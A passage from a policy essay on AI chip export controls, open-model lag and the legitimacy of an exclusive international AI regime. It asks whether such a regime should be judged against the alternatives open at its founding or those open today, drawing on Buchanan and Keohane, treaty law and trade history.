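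American manufacturers lost market share in the decade after the change, and the industry blamed the rules. It is hard to say how much of the loss the rules caused, because the telecoms crash cut demand soon after they took effect, European manufacturers had recently merged into larger firms, and customers order so few big satellites each year that a handful of contracts can shift market share substantially. The substitutes also depended more on American parts than they appeared to. Thales Alenia dropped the product line in 2013, after it emerged that an American supplier had sold the company controlled parts as uncontrolled ones.

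### Chinese chips since 2022

The best current evidence comes from US controls on advanced AI chips, introduced in October 2022. The US and its allies also restrict sales of the machines that make these chips.

Chinese manufacturers have gained much of their home market since then. Nvidia, the leading American maker of AI chips, claimed 95% of it before the controls. In 2025 Nvidia had 55% and Chinese firms had 41%, according to figures from the research firm IDC in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia market share in China falls to less than 60%*. Of the roughly 2 million chips IDC counted for the first half of 2026, 678,000 (34%) were Nvidia's and 572,000 (28%) were Huawei's, according to The Standard's *Nvidia's China AI-chip share falls as Huawei closes gap, report finds*. The domestic share had passed 50% by July, according to Li (2026) in *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules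 frontier training*. Other estimates differ widely. Park's *The Great Decoupling* cites a projection by the broker Bernstein of only about 8% for Nvidia in 2026, a figure that is hard to reconcile with IDC's count.

Domestic chipmakers can gain market share without replacing the supply that was lost. Nvidia's shipments fell 44% from a year earlier, or by about 530,000 chips, while Huawei's rose by at most about 270,000. Other Chinese makers also grew, but part of the domestic gain in share came from Nvidia selling less.

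Chip counts also don't show how powerful each chip is. The research institute Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and that its chips will stay three to four years behind through 2030. The main bottleneck for now is high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI processors need close by. With only Chinese-made memory, Huawei's output could remain around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. The Chinese memory maker CXMT has begun producing a generation that South Korean firms were shipping in 2022, but only a fifth of its output is usable, according to Hindustan Times' *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard*.

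China has meanwhile continued to use a lot of foreign computing power. Associated Press' *Treasury Secretary Says No Further Restrictions are Needed for Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026) reports that the US government had approved the sale of 879,868 mid-range chips to companies with Chinese ties by May 2026, though some of those sales may not have been completed. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed products to China in the quarter to 25 October and then stopped shipping them, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China*. About 600,000 of its H200 chips were in Hong Kong, pending Beijing's permission to enter the mainland. Hindustan Times reported an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that nearly a quarter of China's AI computing power came from capacity rented abroad and a further fifth from smuggled chips.

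Defence24's *Why have US chip export controls failed?* argues that the controls built up China's industry. It points to three state investment funds for semiconductors, of $22 billion in 2014, $29 billion in 2019 and $47.5 billion in 2024, and to Chinese developers who learned to train good models with less computing power. But the first two funds came before the October 2022 controls, and the first came before even the restrictions that Defence24 dates from 2018, so China wanted its own chip industry anyway. Beijing has also held back imports that Washington allows, so American policy isn't the only reason Chinese companies buy domestic chips. Beijing does this partly because it fears being cut off, however.

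The opposing view is that the controls have worked. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* attributes Huawei's weak position to the controls on chipmaking equipment, which have kept its manufacturer, SMIC, from adopting more advanced production methods. It finds that even if Huawei made 2 million AI chips in 2026 and 4 million in 2027, the computing power of its output would fall from 4% to 2% of Nvidia's. IDC's count for the first half of 2026 suggests that even these production figures were too high. The November 2026 rule on renting computing power abroad is adding to the pressure. Tencent's president said that it "sets everyone back in China", according to The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang is back*.

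Both views can be right, because they are about different things. Chinese chipmakers now have the customers and money to improve, and China has less computing power than it would have had with free access to Nvidia's best products. Nobody can observe how large the Chinese industry would be today without the controls.

*Recursive Self-Denial*, a December 2026 paper by the research firm Rhodium Group, projects how many times more computing power the United States would have than Chinese firms, depending on how strictly the United States enforces its controls and how quickly Chinese chip production grows.

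| US policy | Gap in 2027 | Gap in 2030, slow Chinese growth | Gap in 2030, fast Chinese growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese firms may rent through US cloud companies | 7 times | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict enforcement | 12 times | 17 times | 5 times |

If Chinese production grows at the same speed under either policy, strict enforcement leaves the United States further ahead in every column. But if strict enforcement makes Chinese production grow quickly when it would otherwise grow slowly, the gap in 2030 is fivefold under both policies. Strict enforcement would then have widened the American lead for a few years but left China with a much stronger industry. Supporters and opponents of the controls disagree largely about whether enforcement speeds up Chinese production, and Rhodium doesn't claim that it does.

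### When Washington cut off foreign users

The United States has also briefly restricted access to the models themselves. In 2026 the American developer Anthropic announced that governments and institutions in fifteen partner countries would get access to Mythos, its most advanced model. Less than two weeks later, the US government told Anthropic to cut off all foreign access to Mythos and to Fable, a more limited public version. In June it also barred OpenAI from publicly releasing GPT-5.6. The government later lifted both restrictions (Winter-Levy and colleagues, 2026, *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*, Carnegie Endowment).

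The restrictions were too short to create a rival industry, but they showed allies that access could disappear within days. Winter-Levy and colleagues at Carnegie think the best response depends on how fast AI advances and on the "frontier premium", how much better the best systems are than cheap or open alternatives. They combine the two into four scenarios. In "Chokepoint World", progress is fast and the premium is large, so the United States has both the means and the motive to restrict its best models. The others are "Transform or Die", "Tiered Access" and "Adopt for Advantage". They think that in almost every scenario a middle power gains from controlling something AI developers need, such as a step in the chip supply chain.

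That kind of leverage can get a country better treatment, but it doesn't give anyone else a second source of frontier AI. It may even weaken a possible rival coalition. The four chip-supply countries among MacAskill's founders, for instance, are some of the countries a rival project would most need.

A few proposals would create a real alternative. Anton Leicht, a Carnegie fellow, wants allied democracies to build their own frontier models. Reed, introducing an interview with him, puts the cost at about $500 billion over four years. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* is also more hopeful about collective efforts than national ones. *The Great AI Game*, from the Austrian institute oiip, is more sceptical and argues that no state except the United States and China can secure every layer of the supply chain, however much it spends. A coalition might get round this by pooling its members' resources,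 but it would still need chips that neither great power could withhold.

Other governments are trying to stay on good terms with both sides. Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica, the American-led supply-chain group, and three weeks later became a founding member of China's World AI Cooperation Organisation, according to Business Standard's *As US and China form AI blocs, countries increasingly torn between them*. The State Department has since said that countries can't be trusted partners in Pax Silica while substantively taking part in initiatives with a competing vision. Hedging may be a small state's most valuable alternative, and it costs much less than a frontier laboratory, but it works only as long as both powers tolerate it.

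### What the open-model lag measures

Excluded states might not need their own laboratory if they can download someone else's model. Developers of open-weight models publish the weights, so anyone with suitable hardware can run and adapt them. In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the best open models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months.

The estimate uses an index that combines many benchmark scores. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, Epoch took the best open model available and looked for the latest date on which the leading closed model was not significantly better. An open model counts as caught up if it beats the older closed one in at least 5% of statistical resamplings of the scores. If the open model must instead have the higher estimated score, the lag grows to six months.

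The true gap between open and closed models may be larger. Epoch AI notes that open models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers tune them more heavily to public ones. It also notes that the leading closed laboratories don't always release their best systems. *How far behind are open models* argues that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two, though it warns that its data are imperfect. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the lag in cyber capabilities at six to seven months.

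Even a lag of exactly four months would be weak evidence of whether an excluded state could train its own model. Many of the strongest open models come from a few Chinese companies, whose engineers and computing power most states can't match. Those companies have also relied on American technology. The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts* reported that a recent study found numerical patterns in leading Chinese open models, which suggest their developers trained them on banned Nvidia chips. American laboratories also accuse Chinese ones of distillation, or training a model on a stronger one's answers. An effective exclusive regime would try to stop both practices, so today's lag depends partly on how open the current system still is.

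A downloaded model can still support a country's hospitals, schools and businesses, and no foreign government can switch it off. It is therefore a real alternative to buying access from the regime, but it falls further behind closed models as they improve. If open releases stopped while closed models kept improving, a lag of four months would grow to 28 months after two years.

### A harder test for the regime

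When exclusion produces capable rivals, a regime judged against the alternatives available today has to perform better to pass. In the worked example, the exclusive regime passed in year 15 because moving to the inclusive one would have cost 40 units a year. Suppose the excluded states had responded by building chip plants and training engineers, so that the transition cost only 12. The inclusive regime would then be worth 75 − 12 = 63, against the exclusive regime's 50. With a margin of 10, the exclusive regime would fail unless it raised its benefit to at least 53.

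The excluded states may still have lost out overall. They paid to build the plants and went without better chips in the meantime, and the current baseline doesn't include money already spent. The new rivals might also be unsafe, in which case they wouldn't count as acceptable alternatives.

Denying access can create competitors, so a regime that wants to avoid competition may do better to sell. According to Rhodium Group, opponents of tighter chip controls openly argue for selling to keep China dependent on American computing power. Beijing evidently sees that dependence as a risk, since it has restricted imports of chips that its own companies want to buy. Cheap, reliable access to the regime's models could likewise remove the market for a local developer, even without a ban on local development. The benefits that MacAskill proposes for non-members would make exclusion easier to bear and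 could also make its alternatives disappear faster.

### Which effect wins for AI

Whether exclusion produces rivals depends largely on which goods the excluded state needs from abroad and how few suppliers make them. A ban on finished chips protects local chipmakers from competition, but a ban on the machines and memory they need holds them back. The American controls ban both, which helps to explain why Chinese makers are winning customers while their products remain years behind. If only one or two foreign companies can make an essential machine, it may be a long time before a guaranteed home market helps.

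The excluded market must also be big enough to pay for the learning. Chinese buyers took about 2 million AI chips in six months, and China was subsidising its chip industry long before the controls. Few other countries could support even one advanced chipmaker from domestic sales. For most of them, exclusion seems more likely to leave fewer alternatives, unless they can pool demand or buy from a rival that a larger country has built.

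*No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) says that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power ended up in China. Leaks on this scale help excluded laboratories keep up and preserve their skills, but they also take customers away from domestic chipmakers. Strict enforcement gives those customers back, but it may leave the laboratories short of computing power before domestic chips are good enough. The smaller Chinese developers are the most exposed because, Hindustan Times reported, they make no profit and must keep releasing models to raise money. The bank UBS thinks domestic firms could supply nearly 90% of China's AI processors in 2028, but some of these developers may not survive until then.

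An exclusive AI regime could also go further than any of these precedents. Export controls stop a company from selling but leave the buyer free to build a substitute. MacAskill's draft restricts large training runs themselves, so a state that had spent ten years developing its own chips could still lose all AI-related trade the first time it used them to train a frontier model.

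## Judging the regime by the choice its founders faced

A state that loses its trade because it trained a model on its own chips will ask why it should accept the penalty. The founders will probably answer that the terms were public from the start, that the arrangement was better than anything else on offer then, and that other countries have planned around it since. This answer relies on the founding baseline, which is the set of alternatives that were open when the regime began.

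### Two tests with one baseline

An evaluator can use the founding baseline in two ways. One is to ask whether the founders' decision was justified by what they knew at the time. In the running example, they expected an excluded state to get 60 units a year under the exclusive regime, and the best alternative offered 55, so the decision passes. The other is to compare what the regime delivers now with the alternatives available at the founding. In year 15 the state gets 50, which is 5 less than the old alternative offered but within the margin of 10, so the regime passes this test too. It would fail if the state's benefit fell below 45.

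The decision test depends only on evidence from year 0, so nothing the regime does later can change the verdict. That is reasonable for deciding whether to blame the founders but a poor basis for a continuing right to rule, because a regime that passed would still pass if it stopped paying excluded states altogether. Buchanan and Keohane argue that an institution's claim to rule weakens if it can't do the things its defenders cited to justify having it. The results test fits this view better than the decision test does.

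But the results test uses a standard that never rises. In the example, the inclusive regime's value before transition costs grows from 65 to 75 over the fifteen years, while the standard stays at 45. If AI makes the world much richer, a regime could stay above 45 while passing on a tiny share of the gains. Buchanan and Keohane would still object, since they think an institution that achieves much less than it easily could has leaders who are either incompetent or not serious about its purpose. The test can also be too harsh, because a regime would fail it if a war pushed the benefit down to 40, even if every alternative would have done worse.

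### Why hold everyone to the founding choice?

The argument starts from the premise that the states that signed agreed to the terms knowing what they would give up and what they would get. A state that receives what it was promised can't complain merely because a better offer turns up later, just as a borrower who fixes a loan at 5% has no claim on the lender when rates fall to 3%. But this premise covers only the states that signed. In MacAskill's design, nine founders settle the treaty, and most other countries face conditions for good standing that they had no part in negotiating.

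The next premise is that countries rely on the agreement. Once the regime is running, the Netherlands might turn down outside orders for chipmaking machines, and later members might buy equity. If anyone could reopen the bargain whenever circumstances changed, fewer countries would make commitments like these. Excluded states rely on the agreement too. Suppose one of them closed its laboratory because the founders led it to expect 60 a year, and it now gets 50. It has given up something it can't easily recover, and it seems to have a fair claim to the missing 10. The regime passes both founding tests, so neither test reveals this claim.

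An exclusive AI regime can worsen today's alternatives, for example by tightening chip controls in year 8, but it can't change the options its founders had in year 0. This is probably the best reason to judge the regime against those original options, though it holds only after the founding. Before then, the founders help write the forecasts that define the other options, and they have an interest in making them look grim. They can also change those options before anyone else signs.

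### Signing when refusal is ruinous

Consent supports the regime only if a state could reasonably have refused. Buchanan and Keohane note that consent is generally thought to need "substantial" voluntariness before it can make an institution legitimate, though they accept that people may disagree about how much is enough. They doubt that weak states join the WTO voluntarily. One of their examples is the Uruguay Round, the trade negotiations of 1986–94 that created the WTO, in which they say poor countries' alternatives were so unattractive that their consent to the new rules was merely nominal.

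The other negotiators partly created those alternatives. The journalist Raghavan (1990), in *U.S., EEC PRESSURE TACTICS TO FORCE THIRD WORLD CONFORM*, reported that under American and European proposals, developing countries would have to accept the whole package of new rules or leave the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the WTO's predecessor. The United States and the European Community were also threatening to leave the GATT if they couldn't get enough support. They left it when the WTO replaced it in 1995, so a country that rejected the package could no longer rely on the market access they had given it under the old rules.

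In *Power politics and the institutionalization of international relations*, the political scientist Gruber (2009) offers a general theory that fits such cases. He accepts that institutions can help self-interested states cooperate over long periods, but he denies that all participants shape them equally. Some have more influence because they mind the existing situation least. Others can make it impossible to keep the existing situation, as he thinks the architects of Europe's monetary regime did. A state may then join an institution that leaves it worse off than before, because it can no longer choose the earlier situation it would have preferred.

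Suppose a country gets 55 units a year under trade rules that let anyone buy advanced chips. Several chip-producing states then set up an exclusive AI regime and stop selling to outsiders. The country would now get 25 units outside the regime and 40 as a junior member, so it signs. The regime passes if it is judged from the day of signing, because the country gains 15 by joining. But the country still gets 15 less than it did before the founders acted, which is more than the margin of 10, so the regime fails if it is judged from that earlier date.

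The founding baseline should therefore start before the founders begin to close off alternatives, even if nobody signs anything until years later. Finding that date could be difficult. If a regime grew out of the current American export controls, an evaluator might have to start the baseline before October 2022, although the officials who wrote those controls weren't planning a treaty.

Gruber's wider theory is disputed. In *Has Realism Become Cost-Benefit Analysis?*, a review of Gruber's book *Ruling the World*, Rosecrance praises Gruber's insights into why states join international institutions but disagrees with his explanation of why such institutions have grown in number and strength. The objection to consent relies only on the insights into why states join, which Rosecrance praises.

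The founders might reply that they are free to cooperate with each other and that nobody has a right to buy their chips. They have a point, since a seller who stops selling hasn't necessarily wronged the customer. But even if the founders acted within their rights, the junior member's signature shows only that it preferred 40 to 25, not that it preferred the regime to what it had before. Without free consent, the founding baseline loses its first premise, but an evaluator can still use it to compare today's 50 with the original 55.

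### Later governments and old forecasts

By year 15 few of the officials who signed will still be in office, and by year 40 much of the population will be people who had no say in the choice. The usual reply is that treaties bind states, whoever governs them, and that no long-term agreement could survive if every election cancelled it. Later citizens also inherit the benefits. This reply works well for a treaty that a new government can leave without too much difficulty, but less well when skills and industries disappear in the meantime, because the choice is then hardest to reverse for the people who had no say in it.

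A country's later leaders can turn against a bargain that the country helped to dictate. Goldstein and Sykes of Stanford attribute the informal American exit from the WTO under President Trump to two decades of frustration in both parties. They blame the WTO's rigidity, including its single undertaking (members take the rules as one package), its reliance on consensus, and an appeals body that in practice treated its own rulings as binding precedent. They think the original GATT was, on balance, more flexible. The case suggests that a founding agreement loses political support if it is hard to adjust, though losing support doesn't make its terms unfair.

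Forecasts about AI become outdated even faster than governments change. Finke expects a state's assessment of AI's risks and benefits to change more quickly than its views in other policy areas. He also thinks that what states want from an agreement may be sensitive to the gap between the leading country and the next one. He assumes a seven-month American lead, which could disappear before enough parliaments had ratified a treaty.

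A decision can pass the test despite this, since a forecast can be reasonable when people make it and wrong a year later. But founders who know that their forecasts will become outdated must also justify how long they commit themselves and others. Suppose the expected 60 is an average of two equally likely outcomes, 90 and 30, and everyone will know by year 5 which has occurred. If the excluded state could then switch to the inclusive regime and receive 55 a year, it would stay if the outcome were 90 and switch if it were 30. It would therefore expect (90 + 55) ÷ 2 = 72.5 a year from then on, which is 12.5 more than under a permanent exclusive regime. Because that gain is larger than the margin, the founders' decision would fail the test, since they could have chosen the same regime with an option to switch.

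The calculation assumes that the inclusive regime is still available for 55 in year 5. If the exclusive regime removes that option before then, the right to switch is worth much less. Finke proposes an agreement that ends after five years unless the parties accept new conditions or extend it.

### Asking for consent again

Periodic reaffirmation, in which states must renew their consent from time to time, would address some of these problems. Buchanan and Keohane discuss it as a refinement of the view that state consent is enough to make an institution legitimate. The motive is sensible, since states have a legitimate interest in checking whether an institution is doing its job.

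They still deny that consent is sufficient for legitimacy. Many governments are undemocratic and violate their citizens' rights, so they have no legitimacy to pass on. Counting only the consent of democracies avoids this problem, but weak states still lack a real choice, and the chain of delegation from voters to international officials is so long that popular control becomes nominal. Many of the people affected live outside democracies. Because democracies tend to be richer, an institution that answers only to them may even work against the world's poorest people.

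Buchanan and Keohane still presume that democracies' ongoing consent is necessary. In a footnote they mention regular reaffirmation of the founding treaties as one way to put this into practice, but they leave the details open.

Karlsson Schaffer (2010), in *The politics of legitimacy in international institutions*, argues that this combination is unstable. He asks why consent should be necessary if it is often involuntary and nominal. He also finds no rule for counting it, since India and Iceland might be weighted equally or by population, some countries are more democratic than others, and democracies often disagree. The rule would matter a great deal for an exclusive AI regime. If MacAskill's project counted votes by equity and treated renewal as a major decision, the founders could renew it alone with their 67%. If every country had one vote, the nine founders would be a small minority.

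Buchanan and Keohane could answer the first objection by pointing out that a state's refusal to sign is better evidence about the terms than its signature. A weak state may sign because it has no choice, but if it refuses despite the consequences, it is probably telling the truth about how bad the terms are. It can therefore make sense to require consent without treating it as proof that the terms are acceptable. However, this evidence will be missing if the consequences of refusing are so severe that no state refuses.

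Reaffirmation makes this problem worse as dependence grows. In the running example, a government would do worse without an agreement in year 15 than in year 0, so it may well renew even though it is getting less from the regime. Renewal would give new governments a say and let them use current forecasts, but it would not restore a choice the regime had taken away.

Karlsson Schaffer also objects that Buchanan and Keohane don't specify whose benefits count. An agreement to prevent irregular migration might help the governments of rich and poor countries while harming migrants. An AI regime might likewise send generous payments to a government whose researchers have had to emigrate. If that government renewed the agreement, this would be evidence that the government had benefited, but much weaker evidence that its population had.

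### When changed circumstances release a party

International law allows states to escape some treaties when the world changes, but only rarely. Under Article 62 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969), a party can withdraw because of a fundamental change of circumstances only if

- the parties did not foresee the change,
- the original circumstances were an essential basis of their consent, and
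- the change radically transforms the extent of the obligations they still have to perform.

Courts apply these conditions strictly. In 1997 the International Court of Justice considered Hungary's attempt to leave a 1977 treaty with Czechoslovakia to build dams on the Danube. Hungary cited the end of communism, the project's weaker economic prospects and new environmental knowledge. The court found that these changes had not transformed the remaining obligations radically enough to justify leaving.

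An excluded state that had agreed not to train frontier models would probably fail too. Everyone expects AI to change quickly, so it would be hard to call the change unforeseen. If AI came to run most of the economy, the state could argue that obeying the ban had become a far heavier burden than the one it accepted. Losing its alternatives wouldn't help this argument, because that makes leaving the treaty less attractive without adding to the state's obligations under it. Finke thinks a more likely trigger is a non-signatory gaining a realistic chance of developing more advanced AI than the signatories. In an exclusive regime, that would mainly help members who wanted to escape limits on their own development.

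Under an exception in the second paragraph of Article 62, a party can't rely on a change that results from its own breach of the treaty, or of any other international obligation it owes to another party. This follows from the general principle that nobody should profit from their own wrong. Without the exception, a member could escape the treaty by secretly selling banned chips to an outsider and then claiming that the outsider's progress released it.

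The wording of this exception doesn't cover a regime that changes circumstances lawfully, for example by tightening chip controls as the treaty permits. A regime that points to the lack of alternatives is also asking to be judged by a lower standard, not to be excused from an obligation. The exception is therefore only an analogy, and how far the analogy holds depends on whether the objection is to the wrongdoing or to relying on an excuse one has created.

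Contract law sometimes rejects an excuse because the party relying on it created it. In a Canadian case that the Privy Council in London decided in 1935, a fishing company had chartered a trawler that needed a licence. The company applied for five licences, received three and assigned them to other boats. It then argued that the lack of a licence had ended the charter. The company lost because its own choice of boats had left the trawler without a licence, even though that choice broke no rule. An evaluator who applied this reasoning to an exclusive AI regime would not lower the standard because of alternatives the regime had chosen to close off, even lawfully.

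Defenders of the regime could reply that the signatories accepted this risk when they gave the regime the power to tighten controls. That is a good reply to a state that freely signed a treaty spelling out the power. It has little force against states that never signed, and it is weaker when the regime itself decides what is lawful. Under MacAskill's draft, the founders could vote that a rival was not in good standing and so close it off without breaching the treaty.

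## Judging the regime by the alternatives open today

When the founders vote that a rival is not in good standing and the rival shuts down, excluded states have one fewer option. An evaluator who uses the current baseline compares the regime only with the options that remain. The regime passes if none of them would do significantly better, regardless of what happened to the others.

### Buchanan and Keohane on time

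The wording of Buchanan and Keohane's comparative benefit condition favours judging a regime by the alternatives open today. They write the condition in the present tense, which suggests that an alternative must be feasible and accessible now. They later say that an institution meeting the condition provides goods "not readily obtainable without it". They are most explicit when they distinguish comparative benefit from integrity, writing that comparative benefit measures benefit "solely in terms of the current situation".

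That last remark supports the current baseline less strongly than it might seem to. Buchanan and Keohane are explaining why integrity is the more forward-looking virtue, since an institution that has it will probably stay effective even if its goals change. They are contrasting the present with the future, and they don't consider whether the institution itself caused the present situation. Their text still supports the current baseline, but they probably didn't choose that baseline with a regime that removes its competitors in mind.

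This baseline is appealing because people can only choose among the options they have. In year 15 of the running example, an excluded state that left the exclusive regime for the inclusive one would go from 50 units a year to 35. The inclusive regime would have been worth 65 units if nobody had closed off any options, but that amount is no longer available to the state's government to pay for things like hospitals.

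In *Legitimacy, Metacoordination and Context-Dependence*, the philosophers Maffettone and Ulas (2019) argue that the process by which people agree on criteria of legitimacy should often be more demanding before an institution exists than afterwards, because dismantling an institution can do far more harm than never creating it.

Their example is the euro. The founding states had different and often self-interested motives, several ratified the treaty by a simple parliamentary majority, and only a few held referendums. Maffettone and Ulas think this was too little agreement for such a large step. But a country that left now would need about a year to bring back its own currency, during which savers might withdraw their money and the state might default. They therefore think every country should have held a referendum at the start, but that referendums on staying would be a mistake today. For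 now, they would accept tacit consent.

### The level a regime must reach

The effect of closures on the test is easiest to see with a formula. Let *B* be the yearly benefit that an excluded state gets from the regime, and *m* the margin for "significantly greater". Each alternative has a yearly value *V* and a transition cost *C*, spread over the years. An alternative does significantly better than the regime if

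*V* − *C* > *B* + *m*.

The regime passes if this holds for no alternative, which means that

*B* ≥ (the highest *V* − *C* among the alternatives) − *m*.

The right-hand side, or passing level, was 65 − 10 − 10 = 45 at the founding and is 75 − 40 − 10 = 25 in year 15. The inclusive regime has improved by 10 units, but the loss from switching to it has grown by 30, so the exclusive regime has to deliver 20 less than before.

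Each unit that the exclusive regime adds to the transition cost of the best alternative lowers the passing level by one unit, until another alternative becomes the best. In year 15, having no agreement is worth 30. If the transition cost of the inclusive regime rose from 40 to 45, the passing level would fall from 25 to 20. Any further increase would change nothing, because the state would then do better with no agreement than with the inclusive regime. The exclusive regime could lower the level further only if it also made having no agreement worse.

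It has already done some of that in the running example. The table separates the two effects in year 15.

| What the regime's closures have done | Inclusive regime after transition cost | No agreement | Passing level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 65 | 45 | 55 |
| Made no agreement worse | 65 | 30 | 55 |
| Raised the transition cost | 35 | 45 | 35 |
| Both | 35 | 30 | 25 |

While the inclusive regime is easy to reach, a worse outcome without an agreement doesn't change the minimum the exclusive regime must offer to pass, but it lowers that minimum by another 10 units once the inclusive regime is hard to reach. If an excluded state can still manage tolerably on its own, the minimum therefore can't fall as far.

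Closures work differently if, as in Buchanan and Keohane's wording, excessive transition costs rule an alternative out instead of being subtracted from its value. Suppose that costs above 30 units a year are excessive. An inclusive regime that costs 30 to reach counts at its full value of 75, and the passing level is 65. If the cost rises to 31, the inclusive regime is ruled out. The remaining alternative is having no agreement, valued at 30, and the passing level falls to 20. If having no agreement isn't an institutional alternative, the exclusive regime has no competitor left and can't fail the comparison. With a cut-off, a small increase in an alternative's transition cost therefore usually doesn't help the exclusive regime, but an increase that crosses the cut-off can decide whether the regime passes.

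### The self-validation argument

The formula suggests a serious objection to the current baseline: a regime can validate itself by destroying its competitors. The argument has three premises.

1. Under the current baseline, a regime passes if no acceptable alternative that people can reach today would do significantly better after transition costs.
2. A regime can make alternatives worse or harder to reach without delivering anything more itself.
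3. Conduct that does nothing except take options away from excluded states can't strengthen the regime's right to rule them.

The first two premises imply that a failing regime can pass by removing options. Under the third, passing this way shouldn't count in the regime's favour.

The first premise only restates the test. The second is an empirical claim, and the history of Urenco and of Chinese chipmakers suggests that attempts at closure can backfire. But the second premise needs to be true only some of the time, and a small closure may be enough. Suppose that in year 15 the transition cost of the inclusive regime is still only 10, so the passing level is 55 and the exclusive regime, at 50, fails. If the exclusive regime adds 5 units to the transition cost, the passing level falls to 50 and the regime passes. To pass without raising the transition cost, it would have to deliver 5 more units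 to each excluded state, which for a hundred states would take at least 500 units a year. One new rule on chip exports might raise the transition cost for all of them at once.

Most disagreement will probably be about the third premise. A defender of the current baseline can say that legitimacy isn't a reward for good behaviour. If the owner of a toll bridge burns down all the other bridges, travellers still have a good reason to use the one that is left.

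People who need the last bridge have a reason to cross it, but that isn't a reason to accept that its owner may set the toll. Buchanan and Keohane draw a similar distinction, holding that an institution can serve someone's interests without being legitimate. But they also think a useful institution gives people a moral reason not to interfere with it. Somebody who burned the last bridge in protest would strand everyone who needed to cross. So the third premise seems right about the owner's claim to set the toll, but much less so about other people's duty to leave the bridge standing.

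It also applies only to conduct that does nothing but remove options. A regime that closes a dangerous laboratory makes people safer too, and that needs a separate assessment.

### Costs that people would really bear

One reply to the argument is that people bear the transition costs no matter who caused them. If moving to the inclusive regime costs 40 units a year, somebody has to go without 40 units' worth of other things, and an evaluator who ignores this will recommend moves that leave people worse off.

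This is a good reply to anyone who wants to dismantle the regime at once, but it doesn't show that the regime has a strong claim to rule. An evaluator has options besides endorsing the regime or dismantling it. One can deny that what an excluded state would lose by leaving counts in the regime's favour, and still advise that state to stay for now while pressing for different terms.

Maffettone and Ulas consider a version of the objection. If an institution is held to looser standards once it is hard to dismantle, powerful founders have an incentive to skip the difficult negotiations at the start and entrench it. They concede that this is a real hazard but compare it to insurance, which is worth having although it makes some people careless. The comparison also supports the critic, because insurers tolerate some carelessness but don't pay a policyholder who sets fire to his own house. An evaluator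 could likewise take account of most of the difficulties of transition but not count in a regime's favor those it created on purpose.

Following the philosopher Bernard Williams, Maffettone and Ulas hold that people's acceptance of an institution doesn't count if the institution's own power produced it. For the same reason, an institution gains no legitimate powers from a sense of crisis that it manufactured to get them. But this principle is about manufactured beliefs. If the regime has closed off the better alternatives, an excluded state that thinks it has nowhere better to go is correct. Covering such closures would require extending the principle to manufactured facts, which is a substantial step.

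### What makes a transition cost excessive

Buchanan and Keohane don't define "excessive", so one might hope to solve the problem by interpreting the word to exclude any costs that the regime created. The regime then couldn't use those costs to disqualify an alternative.

The ordinary meaning of "excessive" doesn't help much. A cost can be excessive because it is too large to bear, whatever its cause, or because it is larger than it ought to be, like an exit fee that a phone company has inflated to keep its customers. On the second reading, costs that a regime has inflated are the clearest examples, so the alternative is excluded from the comparison and the regime benefits from the inflation after all.

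The critic therefore needs a more specific rule, under which an evaluator counts only the transition costs that would have existed without the closures. In the running example these are 10 units, so the inclusive regime is worth 65 and the exclusive regime fails. But finding the 10 means working out what would have happened without the closures, which is hard to call a judgment solely about the current situation. The rule amends Buchanan and Keohane's condition more than it interprets it. It is also incomplete, because a regime can make an alternative less valuable, or impossible, without changing its transition cost.

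The rule could also penalize a regime for being useful. Suppose an excluded state's hospitals have spent ten years adapting their records and training to the regime's models because the models are excellent. Leaving would now be expensive, but the regime caused that expense by providing a good service. A rule that disregarded every cost the regime had caused would treat these hospitals like a bankrupt chip plant. The critic has to separate the costs of closure from the ordinary costs of leaving something that works, and the word "excessive" doesn't specify how.

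### Integrity and the duty to improve

Comparative benefit is only one of Buchanan and Keohane's criteria, and a regime that removes its rivals may fail another, integrity. They say it would undermine the WTO's legitimacy if it claimed to bring the benefits of freer trade to all its members but consistently adopted policies that shut the weaker ones out. They also cite research by the political scientist Randall Stone, who found that the International Monetary Fund in the 1990s was more lenient with borrowers that had rich and powerful patrons.

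An exclusive AI regime could fail in the same way if it promised to help excluded states develop their own industries and then bought up those industries to close them. But a regime that openly announced that it would be the only frontier developer, as one based on MacAskill's draft would, could stop a competitor without breaking a promise, and so without failing the criterion.

The duty to improve covers some of what integrity misses. Buchanan and Keohane criticise institutions that achieve much less than they easily could. This criticism applies even if no rival exists, because it compares the institution with what it could itself do. If the exclusive regime delivers 50 units to an excluded state and could easily deliver 65, the criticism still holds when the regime has closed every alternative.

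It is a weaker safeguard than competition. Buchanan and Keohane say only that such a failure "could impugn" legitimacy, and only indirectly, through what it reveals about the leaders. A well-run regime that keeps improving might fully meet their standard while still removing alternatives that would have served excluded states better. The duty is to provide the benefits that justified creating the institution, so whether an excluded state can complain also depends on whom the founders promised to benefit. If they justified the regime mainly by safety, an excluded state that gets little money from it may have no complaint under this duty.

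### Who keeps the obstacle in place

The most useful reply comes from work on feasibility. Wiens (2012), in *Demands of Justice, Feasible Alternatives, and the Need for Causal Analysis*, argues that showing a reform is feasible requires explaining what causes the present situation and whether the same causes would block the reform.

Wiens's main example is a proposal by the philosopher Thomas Pogge for a levy on natural resources to help the world's poor. A charge of $3 a barrel on oil would raise an estimated $90 billion a year, or about 0.14% of global product, and Pogge concludes that the scheme is clearly possible. Wiens replies that even a small sum can be hard to agree on. Exporters would worry about demand, importers would resist higher prices, and politicians tend to prefer short-term gains. Wiens thinks Pogge won't have shown that his plan is feasible until he explains how it would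 overcome such obstacles.

Someone who claims that a reform is infeasible faces the same demand. If the founders say that an inclusive regime is infeasible, one can ask what makes it so. It helps to assess their answer by Wiens's rule that, when we judge what an agent ought to do, we assume the agent is willing to do it and to bear the burdens morality requires. A reform can then be infeasible for an agent because other people resist it, but not because the agent itself is reluctant, since otherwise anyone could escape a duty by refusing to perform it.

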